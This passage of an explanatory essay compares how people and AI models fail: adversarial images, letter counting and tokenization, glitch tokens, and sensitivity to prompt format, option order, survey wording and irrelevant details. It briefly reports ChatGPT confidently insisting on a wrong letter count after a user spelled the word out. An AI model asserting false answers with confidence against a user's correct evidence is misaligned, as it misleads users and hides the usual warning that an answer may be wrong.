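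The viewers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short display ensured that they made some mistakes, so even a small effect of the alterations would show up. It also left little time for feedback between the brain's visual areas, which made the comparison with the networks fairer because they had no feedback either.

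Elsayed and colleagues tested whether altered pictures are harder to recognise simply because the changes make the picture worse. They turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it, and it then had almost no effect on networks. Viewers made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the upside-down one, and in each of the three pairs of classes, between 63% and 72% of viewers did worse with the upright pattern.

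In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, viewers might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which poor picture quality can't explain.

The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of viewers, and reports error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down pattern. The attacks of Elsayed and colleagues succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on networks that had not been used to design the changes.

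Some of the effect on people may also come from ordinary damage to the picture. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still misidentified 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. A change that covers an important part of the animal could cause the extra errors without making a cat look like a dog.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In eight experiments with 1,800 participants, Zhou and Firestone (2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*) showed people images that had misled networks. In most cases, they asked participants to predict which label the network had chosen. Many of the images were meaningless patterns rather than altered photographs, and a network had classified them as objects. AlexNet, for example, had labelled a golden blob "bagel".

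People did better than chance in every experiment. When choosing between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify even these images.

That 88% is a share of participants, not of correct guesses. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), pointed out that a participant could count as agreeing with the network after matching it on two images out of 48. By the same measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. The reply recalculated the results as the average share of images that participants and the network labelled the same way.

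| What participants saw | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless pattern, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Meaningless pattern, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Meaningless pattern, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Meaningless pattern, 48 labels, give own answer | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight images like television static, match one to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
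| Altered handwritten digit, nine wrong digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional object, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, people matched the network about 10% of the time whether they were guessing its answer or giving their own, so thinking about the machine did not improve their predictions. They probably looked for the label that best fitted the picture, which was sometimes the network's choice too.

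Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong options harder to rule out. For an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", they offered volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Over ten such images, people's average agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random wrong options to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network had assigned its label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

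Zhou and Firestone had expected limits of this kind. They doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the panda picture, but thought this might reflect the limits of human eyes and computer screens more than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the same method produces some images people can decipher and others they can't, and that some attacks only change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. Limited eyesight could explain why people overlook the pattern in the panda picture, but not why the pattern affects the network's answer more than the clearly visible panda does.

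The experiments show that the networks' errors are not arbitrary. For example, the golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can think something looks like a bagel without thinking that it is one, while these networks had to output a label and had no way to indicate the difference. That is a good reason not to treat every strange label as a sign that networks see in a way foreign to people. It is little help in predicting a network's label, however, because the person predicting would have to pick from 1,000 options instead of two.

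### Small shifts with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to testing the original kind of image, with faint changes and no time limit. They showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a certain class. For example, both copies might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and participants had to choose the more cat-like one.

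Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants, and the changes ranged from 2 to 16 steps of brightness. Participants chose the copy altered in the relevant direction more often than chance. In the omelette type of experiment, they chose the expected copy 52% of the time even when the change was only two steps, where chance was 50%. A network that had not been used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

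The omelette design is persuasive because people gave different answers about the same two pictures when the question changed. If they had just been choosing the sharper or less distorted copy, they would have chosen the same one each time. But the question is an odd one, and a slight preference between two omelettes is a much smaller effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat. When participants had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors, even with the largest changes.

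Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They found the effect with image changes designed using two quite different types of network, so it probably doesn't depend on one type closely resembling the brain. This fits the proposal that some non-robust features are small parts of things people see.

People are therefore not strictly immune. Their choices move in the same direction as a network's, but far less. In the omelette comparison, people's choices moved 2 points from chance and the network's moved 35. Predicting a network's behaviour from people's would therefore underestimate the size of the effect, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust the network's answer.

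### Changes that people see and the model does not register

A model can also make the opposite error and still recognise an image that has been altered until it looks like noise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs until they looked like coloured noise, requiring each change to exceed a set minimum and the network to keep giving the original, correct label. In the usual attack, a small change alters the label.

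The network's accuracy stayed at 100%, with almost complete confidence, however much the pictures were altered. People recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures, which were only 32 pixels wide, but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, and for most of those they chose "cannot tell". When someone names an object confidently and correctly, we normally assume they can see it, and the network's answers would lead us to assume the same of the network.

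Only five people took part, and the 8% comes from 12 judgements. The fall is so steep that a larger study would probably find it too, but the exact figures are unreliable. People also did about as badly with random noise of the same size, so their failure needs no special explanation, but it is surprising that the network's answer stayed the same.

The signal survived because Borji had fitted each change to one particular network. A second network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures. With larger photographs, the labels hardly carried over to another network. The signal therefore looks more like a quirk of one network than like the shared patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

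Newer systems can also miss a visible difference in a picture that no one tailored to them. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawing that resembles a classic illusion in which two equal arcs look unequal, except that one arc in the drawing really is longer. GPT-4o and Qwen, two models that accept both text and images, treated it as the familiar illusion. This is likely because such pictures nearly always come with the explanation that the arcs are equal, so a model can give the usual answer without comparing them.

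### Training against altered images

One remedy is to include altered images in training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that read handwritten digits, and its error rate on images altered by the gradient-sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still very confident in its wrong answers.

Training a network on altered photographs helps it recognise them but makes it less accurate on unaltered ones. In Borji's tests, an ordinary network got all of the unaltered pictures right and all of the conventionally altered ones wrong, while a network trained on altered images got 74% and 45% right, respectively. This training gave no protection against Borji's reverse attack. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy on unaltered pictures falls because the training stops a network from relying on fragile patterns, some of which help it recognise objects.

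Networks also tend to become more resistant as their training sets grow, according to research that Veerabadran and colleagues cite. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a May 2026 study from ETH Zurich by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, found that altered images still misled the vision-language models in commercial chatbots.

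## Counting the letters in a word

People rely on the letters in a word, but most language models never receive them. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* recounts how a question that exposes this difference spread across social media and technology forums in mid-2024. Asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", chatbots that could write a fluent essay about strawberries often answered two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) reproduces an exchange from that August in which the user spelled the word out and counted three r's. ChatGPT treated this as a clever trick and repeated that there were two.

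In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models how many times each letter occurs in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, miscounted at least one letter in 17% of the words, and most of the models did so in more than half. The researchers did not test people, who would presumably also make some mistakes over 10,000 words. Still, it is hard to imagine an adult who can write an essay but can't count the r's in a word on the screen.

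### How a tokenizer splits words

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most developers build their tokenizers with some version of byte-pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters and a large body of text. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the text, adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merges that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance.

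Suppose the text has only eight words: "berry" three times, "merry" twice, "her" twice and "dry" once. The table shows four rounds, with dots between tokens.

| Round | Most common pair | Occurrences | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | b·e·r·r·y, m·e·r·r·y, h·e·r, d·r·y |
| 1 | e + r | 7 | b·er·r·y, m·er·r·y, h·er, d·r·y |
| 2 | r + y | 6 | b·er·ry, m·er·ry, h·er, d·ry |
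| 3 | er + ry | 5 | b·erry, m·erry, h·er, d·ry |
| 4 | b + erry | 3 | berry, m·erry, h·er, d·ry |

The vocabulary now contains the seven letters and four longer tokens. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "derby" becomes d·er·b·y. Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. If the letters are numbered 1 to 7 and the merged tokens 8 to 11 in order of creation, the model receives "berry" as 11.

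Real tokenizers work the same way on far more text and have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to Fu and colleagues. Other tokenizers split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok.

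### Learning to spell from numbers

The number 11 does not indicate that "berry" has two r's or that it rhymes with "merry". For each token, the network has a list of values, called an embedding, that training adjusts to improve predictions. The network can therefore learn spelling only from text in which a word's spelling affects what comes next, such as acronyms, alliteration, or spelled-out names.

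Models do learn a good deal this way. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read spelling from the internal activity of 16 fairly small models. When a word appeared in a sentence with no question about it, the classifiers could recover its first, last and most frequent letters to some extent in every model. About 70% of this information was already in the embeddings. Larger models did not reliably store more of it with the word. But when the prompt included a question about the spelling, more information appeared where the answer begins, and this increase was greater in larger models. The length of a word was hardly detectable unless the prompt included a question about it.

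People learn letters before they can write fluently, and they write every word letter by letter, so people who can write an essay can also count the letters in a word. This connection depends on literacy. Someone who speaks English perfectly but has never learned to read can talk about strawberries without knowing how many r's the word has.

The models had almost no chance to learn anything about some tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these "glitch tokens" in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared. They noticed that a few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", repeatedly appeared near the centre of the set of embeddings. They then asked models to repeat such strings, which a person could do by copying them. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 answered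 some of the requests with insults, claims that it couldn't hear the user, or the sentence "You are a banana."

Rumbelow and Watkins went through all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that ChatGPT failed to repeat properly. They judged about 241 of these to be "merely confused" and the other 133 or so to be "truly weird". In one of the "merely confused" cases, ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics", a reasonable guess about a fragment that rarely appears alone.

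Their partial explanation is that the tokenizer and the model learned from different text. Byte-pair encoding makes a token out of any string that occurs often enough, and the tokenizer's text seems to have included Reddit usernames, code from online shops and game logs. Developers selected the model's training text more carefully and may have left most of this out, so training hardly ever adjusted the embeddings of these tokens. ChatGPT no longer had the problem by 14 February 2023, but the same cause can affect other models, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to find under-trained tokens automatically.

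### Changing the tokens but not the task

If tokens cause the trouble with letters, models should do better when each token holds fewer letters. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested this as part of a wider study of what 13 models could do with the letters in common words. Nearly all the models could write out a word with spaces between its letters, but they did much worse when asked whether a word contained a certain letter. They also had great difficulty inserting or swapping letters, though they could insert and swap words in a sentence. Command-R+, one of the larger models, was 72.8 percentage points less accurate at inserting letters than at inserting words.

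Edman and colleagues then replaced the words with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". Tokenizers have few long tokens for such strings, so each token held 1.6 characters on average, compared with 5.4 for the real words. A person would probably find nonsense harder to work with than familiar words. The models did at least as well with the nonsense on every task except turning spaced-out letters back into a string, where they sometimes produced a real word, such as "conquer" for "c q n r w".

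Random strings differ from words in more than their tokens, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of tokenization. Singh and Strouse ran a better-controlled experiment with addition. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. No token combined digits with a comma, so Singh and Strouse could make the tokenizer group from the right by adding commas. The table shows one of their sums, with dots between groups, and each model's accuracy on 90 such sums.

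| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Sum | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 did about as well when a # or a $ separated the groups as when a comma did, so the familiarity of commas in large numbers probably doesn't explain why they helped. The extra computation that added tokens allow probably doesn't explain it either, because Singh and Strouse also tried separators between groups counted from the left, which add just as many tokens, and these did not help.

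The errors were strange by human standards. When the sum had more digits than either of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 with left-hand grouping got only 8.25% right. Nearly all its wrong answers had the right length and the first three digits correct, but the fourth digit wrong. In the sum above, the first groups are 830 and 352, which add to a four-digit number. The answer's first token can hold only three of those digits, so the fourth has to start the next token. Carrying makes addition harder for people, but the number of carries made no clear difference to the model.

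This is strong evidence that tokenization can cause errors, because the model and the sums were the same and only the grouping changed. The effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. They suspect larger models are better at overcoming awkward tokens.

The most direct test for letters would use a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, with one byte for each English letter. Edman and colleagues expected such a model to do well on their tasks but couldn't check, because they knew of none trained to follow instructions. Byte-level models are also expensive to train, since the same text becomes about five times as long. Singh and Strouse wanted an even better experiment, training identical models on the same text with different tokenizers, but considered it too expensive for university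 researchers.

### Errors that tokens don't explain

Tokenization doesn't make letter counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves the simple point that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "st" + r's in "raw" + r's in "berry" = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store how many times each letter appears in each token and add up the counts for a word. The question is why models with so much information about spelling failed to do this.

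Fu and colleagues concluded that the models struggled mainly with counting. The models rarely reported letters that a word didn't contain, and they were fairly accurate with letters that occurred once. Errors became much more common when a letter occurred twice or more, and most of the wrong counts were then too low. Across the eight models, the correlation between errors and the number of repeated letters ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, while the correlation with the number of tokens ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. When a letter occurred exactly twice, the models did about equally badly whether both copies were in one token or in two.

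These results count against the idea that the models couldn't tell which letters were in a token, but they are less convincing as evidence that tokenization hardly matters. Fu and colleagues never gave the models the letters separately, so they compared one way of grouping letters into tokens with another. They also told the models to give only the counts, which left no room to write out any working. Most letters that appear in a word appear once, so "one" is a good guess for a model that has to answer immediately from partial information.

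There is some evidence that a model can encode the right count and still give the wrong answer. Acharya and colleagues summarise research on letter counting as finding that early layers encode the count and later layers suppress it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used 10,000 counting questions, split equally among answers of one, two and three. But Acharya and colleagues found that a classifier could seem to detect a count when it was actually using clues such as word length, so they had to design their questions to remove those clues.

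A weaker version of the popular explanation of the strawberry error is that models miscount because the tokens are unfamiliar. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) objects that "strawberry" is a very common word. The objection is a good one, because Fu and colleagues found almost no correlation between errors and how common a word was. But it doesn't affect the better version of the explanation, since a model can process a token millions of times without often encountering its spelling.

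Tokenization explains even less of another well-known error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or 9.8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization, saying that the model receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11" and then compares 11 with 9. But *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in its chat format and always correctly when the question followed a plain "Q:". The numbers were the same in both formats, so their tokens can't be the whole cause.

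Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, traced part of the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.8 to other things the model associates with those numbers. As a date, a section number or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.8. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk from December 2024, Steinhardt described the tool, Monitor, which shows what the active parts of a network respond to. A reader of the forum post that introduced Transluce tried it on letter counting. Llama had answered that there are no r's in "berry", and the active parts included some that respond to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, Llama answered two. One experiment doesn't show how common this is, but the error here seems to have come from the wording of the question, not from the tokens in "berry".

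### Writing out the letters

A model can avoid the problem its tokenizer causes by spelling the word before counting. Each letter it writes becomes a separate token, which it can then use like any other part of the prompt. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly if the user first asked for a list of the letters and then how many r's it contained. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did this without help but took about 22 seconds. According to Fu and colleagues, *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) also recommends having models reason before they answer. In the addition experiments, GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy when solved examples led it to repeat each sum with commas before answering.

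Spelling out a word doesn't always help a model count its letters. In *How many r's in Strawberry?*, a poll of 11 models by the company Opper, eight answered three. Llama 4 Scout wrote out all ten letters correctly, including three r's, and then answered two. The tokenizer can hardly be responsible for that last step. A written chain of thought can also contain the original mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8 step by step, reasons that 11 is greater than 8, and picks 9.11 as the larger number.

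A more reliable remedy is to let the model write and run a short program, since one line of code can count the letters in a word exactly. "Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization" trained the same small Qwen model to use a code interpreter and a search engine, and reports that these tools deal well with such errors. The model on its own may be no better at counting than before, but the user gets the right answer provided the system runs the program. A model that is already confident in its answer may respond without running it.

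### Letter counting in 2026

Leading models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but for a while their success on that question did not reliably predict success on similar ones. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini making mistakes in November 2025 on variations such as "strawberry" with an extra r. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users soon found that it failed on "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026). No one would expect a person who can count the r's in one of these words to have trouble with the other.

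Yank-Jacobs reported in June 2026 that Google's AI Overview still found p's in "Google" and that ChatGPT miscounted the n's in the days of the week. In September a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, although it had just correctly spelled the word with four. The voice claimed to be running on GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee corrected this, saying that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass difficult questions to a stronger model but had not done so.

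People went looking for these failures, so the examples show that consumer products could still miscount in 2026, but not how often. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models, because the voice-mode error came from an older model and an AI Overview has to appear within moments of a search. *Humanity's First Exam*, from a team at Google, found that leading models with time to reason solve nearly all short mathematical and rule-following problems, so it would be surprising if they often failed to spell out a word and count its letters. A user who types or speaks a quick question may not get one of those models or that much reasoning.

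### What the strawberry question measured

A fair test would have to give both people and models the letters. GPT-4o counted the r's correctly once it had a list of the letters, so its wrong answer to the original question was poor evidence that it couldn't reason. The question mostly measured how well a model could recover spelling from tokens and count without writing out any steps. A fluent speaker who can't read couldn't count the r's either, and we wouldn't take that as a sign of low intelligence.

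The input format doesn't fully explain the miscounts, however. GPT-4o already had a method that worked, but used it only when told to. A person who is unsure how to spell a word will usually write it down and check. Tokens are an even weaker explanation for ChatGPT's behaviour in the August 2024 exchange, because the user had already separated the letters. The false confidence is arguably worse for a user than the miscount, since it removes the usual warning that an answer may be wrong.

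How much the error mattered also depended on the task. In 2024 it was a bad reason to doubt a model's essays or algebra, which don't require counting letters, and people who doubted them for that reason were judging the model as they would a human. The error was a much better reason to check the model's work on crosswords, ciphers or anagrams.

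## The same question asked in a different format

Llama's mistake about 9.8 and 9.11 depended on the format of the question. Other language models can also get a question right in one layout and wrong in another. We wouldn't expect this of people, since someone who can answer a question on a printed form can still answer it if the headings are in capitals.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

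Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy changes when only the prompt's layout changes in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They used 53 tasks in which a model classifies a text or chooses between options. Each prompt had an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new case to solve.

The researchers treated the layout of a prompt as a set of separate choices. A prompt has labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", a separator after each label (a colon, a dash or a new line, for instance), something between one field and the next, and sometimes a numbered list. Their program generated new formats by changing the separators, spacing, capital letters and style of numbering. It never changed the words of the labels, and it used only variations that people commonly write. They then defined the format spread of a model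 on a task:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Trying 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers per task, so the program searched for the most and least accurate formats without testing every format on every question. It kept an estimate of each format's accuracy, with an uncertainty range. In each round it drew one plausible value per format from these ranges, tried the format with the highest value on a few more questions, and updated its estimate. The best candidates therefore got most of the testing. The program was limited to 40,000 answers, half for each search.

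With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points on one task. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Adding formats can only widen the spread, so the figures for ten and 320 formats are not comparable.

The table shows some of the single changes that made a large difference, each on a different task.

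| Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces instead of colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| A space added after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Sentences labelled A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| The space removed after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| "comment" and "answer" instead of "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" | 61.4% | 71.4% |
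| "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" instead of "Passage" and "Answer" | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The first task has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.3% means the model was choosing wrong answers quite systematically. Sclar and colleagues did not test people, but nobody would expect a person's accuracy to fall from 83% to 4% because of two colons.

There is no simple rule for writing a good format. Adding a space or using capital letters helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The better of two formats for one model was often not the better one for another. If one format was worse than another for LLaMA-2-7B, it was also worse for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that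 the other led by at least two points in a different format.

People mostly use layout to see where one part of a question ends and the next begins, and then ignore it. A language model predicts its answer from text that includes the punctuation and spacing. Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier, given LLaMA-2-7B's internal activity just before it answered, could identify the prompt's format from among ten with at least 98% accuracy. A person's correct answer is good evidence that they understood the question and could answer it in another layout. This inference lacks construct validity for a language model, because the model's correct answer may depend partly on the layout.

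### Moving the right answer from A to D

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also change a model's score. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in a large test of general knowledge to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C. The higher scores don't reflect extra knowledge, since a program that always answered A would score 100% if every answer were A.

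A model could favour the first option because it comes first or because its label is A. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another test removed them. They measured how much GPT-3.5's success at finding the correct answer varied with the answer's letter. The variation was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so GPT-3.5 mainly preferred certain letters. Some other models still preferred certain positions without the letters. Telling GPT-3.5 to consider the options without bias did not help, and asking it to reason first helped only a little.

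Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported much larger effects, with gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percentage points for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. But they used the correct answers to choose the best and worst order separately for each question. A question therefore adds to the gap if the model gets it right in at least one order and wrong in at least one other. Someone who guessed at random on each of the 24 possible orders of four options would have a gap of nearly 100 points. InstructGPT scored only 33% on the abstract algebra questions, not far above chance, so its gap of 70 points there is not very surprising.

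Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think that order matters mainly when a model is unsure which of its top options is right. One of the order-sensitive questions asks what most items in shops are, even when they are on sale, and its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". A person might well hesitate between those and pick whichever came first. Since people show order effects too, finding them in a model doesn't by itself mean that human behaviour mispredicts the model's. That depends on whether the same changes move both in the same direction.

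### Survey questions that sway people

Survey researchers have studied for decades how the wording of a question changes people's answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this research to compare language models with people. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and made five kinds of change that are known to sway people. They put the original and altered questions to nine models, collecting 50 answers to each. The table counts the models whose answers shifted by a statistically significant amount.

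| Change to the question | Usual effect on people | Models that shifted the same way | Models that shifted the opposite way | No clear shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer ("Wouldn't you agree…?") | More people agree | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverse the order of the options | People favour options near the top | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove the middle option | People move to the mild options on either side | 6 | 1 | 2 |
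| Add "don't know" beside a middle option | Fewer people choose the middle | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | People are less ready to forbid than to refuse permission | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In 21 of the 45 combinations of model and question change, the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, and in ten they shifted in the opposite direction. No model matched people on all five changes. LLaMA-2-70B came closest, matching on four, but its answers shifted 42 points in the opposite direction on the change between allowing and forbidding.

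The two smaller LLaMA-2 models shifted even further on that change, by 55 and 60 points. A tendency to answer A could explain this. Both versions of the question offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", so a model that mostly answered A would answer yes both to allowing something and to forbidding it. These two models also had the strongest preference for the first option when Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the order. If this explanation is right, their apparent preference for the top of the list was probably not the human bias either.

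The researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect people but do alter the tokens a model receives, such as adding typing errors or scrambling letters in the middle of words ("Do you thnik that pvarite citziens"). All nine models shifted significantly in response to at least some of these changes, and the shifts were sometimes larger than those caused by changing the wording. Suggesting an answer moved GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.5 points towards agreement, as it would move people, but scrambling the letters of the original questions moved it 28.7 points the other way. The LLaMA-2 chat models, which had further training on human feedback, usually reacted more strongly to these errors than the versions without it.

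Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with known human trends, not with people who had answered the same altered questions, so they could check the direction of a shift but not whether its size was right. The models are also old. Even so, the results are a good reason not to use a model in place of people when testing the wording of a survey. A model that gives the same opinions as the public may still react differently from people when the wording changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched the public's opinions almost equally well, yet responded to the changes quite differently from each other.

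### Kiwis that were smaller than average

Irrelevant information can also change a model's answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, added irrelevant statements to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

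Adding irrelevant statements to the problems lowered accuracy in every model that had done reasonably well without them. GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini, a small model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant statements, did little to help some models, though a few of the weaker ones improved a lot. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes an earlier set of problems in which irrelevant sentences did more harm when they were on the same topic as the problem.

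Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training text rather than reasoning logically. Part of their evidence was that scores also dropped, though by less, when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem. They wrote that changing names should not cause such variation in a grade-school student who really understood the maths. But they tested no students, and in a revised version of the paper they conceded that the drop from the original problems to the altered ones is not significant under a different statistical test. The effect of the irrelevant statements is much larger and harder to dismiss.

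Still, a child who has learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason might also subtract the five kiwis. Researchers have been wrong about people before. Tjuatja and colleagues mention a study in which models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Its authors assumed that people would not, but found they were wrong when they later tested people.

In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) wrote 25 problems about counting combinations, each in five versions, and gave them to language models and students. In one problem, three girls divide nine pearls between them. The version with irrelevant information adds that the girls are divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. The 35 students were Ukrainians aged 13 to 18, all with experience of maths competitions, and each saw one version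 of every problem. The table compares GPT-4 with the best five students in each of five groups.

| Version of the problem | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 82% |
| With irrelevant information | 64% | 77% |
| In formal mathematical language | 63% | 94% |
| With larger numbers | 70% | 67% |
| As a long story | 74% | 70% |

With irrelevant information added, the students scored 14 points lower and GPT-4 five points lower. The abstract nevertheless states that human performance was unaffected, presumably because the differences were not statistically significant in such a small group. The results are too uncertain to show that students are more easily distracted than GPT-4, but they don't support the assumption that students are immune to distraction. The clearest difference was in the formal version, where GPT-4 did much better than the students.

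Other human data fit the assumption better. In *GSM-Plus* (2024), three adults who had passed a qualifying test scored 96.8% on 50 school maths problems and 98.8% on altered versions. The kiwi problem is one of these easier kinds of problem, and adults who get almost everything right would probably ignore the small kiwis. So whether models differ from people here depends on which people they are compared with and how hard the problems are.

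### Correct answers marked wrong

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity to format comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a character's job is "physician". With one prompt the model writes "physician", and with another it writes "a doctor". A program that counts matching words gives full marks to the first answer and none to the second, so the model seems unable to answer the question when given the second prompt.

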